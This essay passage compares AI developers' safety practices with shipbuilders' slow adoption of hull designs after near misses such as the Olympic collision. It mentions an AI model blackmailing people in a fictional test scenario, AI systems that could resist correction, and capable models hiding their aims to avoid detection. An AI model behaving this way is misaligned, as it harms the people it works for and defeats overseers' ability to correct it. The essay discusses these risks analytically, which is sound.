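AI developers may not be able to learn from disasters as shipbuilders did. If a system became capable enough to resist correction or to help kill very large numbers of people, and its developers did not know that its aims were wrong, nobody might be able to recover from the first such accident. It would then be too late to adopt safety measures in response. The Anthropic researcher evhub, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones, so good behaviour today does not by itself rule out this risk.

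The usual reply, which has a lot of merit, is that smaller incidents come before large ones. The break-ins of July 2026 harmed real companies without killing anyone, and within five months the industry had an accord with the White House, embedded evaluators and dates for hiring auditors. Anthropic changed how it trained its models in response to a blackmail case that was only fictional. AI developers may even have an advantage over shipbuilders, who could not run repeated simulations of a liner sinking.

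But people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. The whole trade knew that the *Great Eastern* had survived striking a rock in 1862, yet owners of liners did not fit inner side skins until fifty years later, after more than 1,500 deaths. In September 1911 the cruiser *Hawke* rammed the *Olympic* and flooded two compartments. The *Olympic* got back to port, which must have seemed good evidence for the design of her sister ship, the *Titanic*, then fitting out in Belfast.

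AI developers could repeat this mistake. People learn most from small incidents when these resemble the large one, but METR's reviewers thought the 2026 models were safe mainly because of what they could not do, and a more capable model may fail differently. A developer may fix a weak model's failure, see better test scores, and conclude more than the evidence supports. One Claude model, for example, had stopped blackmailing people only in the kind of story it had been trained on.

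The reply is probably right about most kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and agents that wreck their users' systems. These harms will produce plenty of warnings, and companies will respond to them. The reply is weakest for deception by much more capable models, because a system that successfully hides its aims produces no small incidents to learn from. How likely such deception is remains an open question, and the history of shipping doesn't help answer it.

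### The differences that matter most

The lack of a reliable way to inspect AI models for safety should change the forecast more than anything else. An inspector could confirm that a tanker had a second hull, so "owners adopt what pays" was a prediction about what owners would actually build. With AI, the same incentive can produce a framework, an audit and an excellent test score for a model that nobody has shown to be safe. Counting published measures will therefore tend to overstate adoption.

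Filters and better training have become so cheap that most leading developers could adopt them without a law, and faster than shipowners adopted the double bottom. Delaying development for safety is harder, because a developer that waits loses more ground to its rivals as development speeds up. If anything, the tanker record understates this difficulty, because no owner who fitted a second hull expected to lose the whole oil trade to a rival without one.

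The small number of developers is the best reason to expect AI companies to do more voluntarily than shipowners did, since six companies can agree to things that thousands of shipowners could not. Anthropic's share structure matters less, as it affects one company and depends on who holds the founders' share. The possibility of a disaster without survivors means more could be lost if companies do too little, but it hardly changes what they are likely to do voluntarily.
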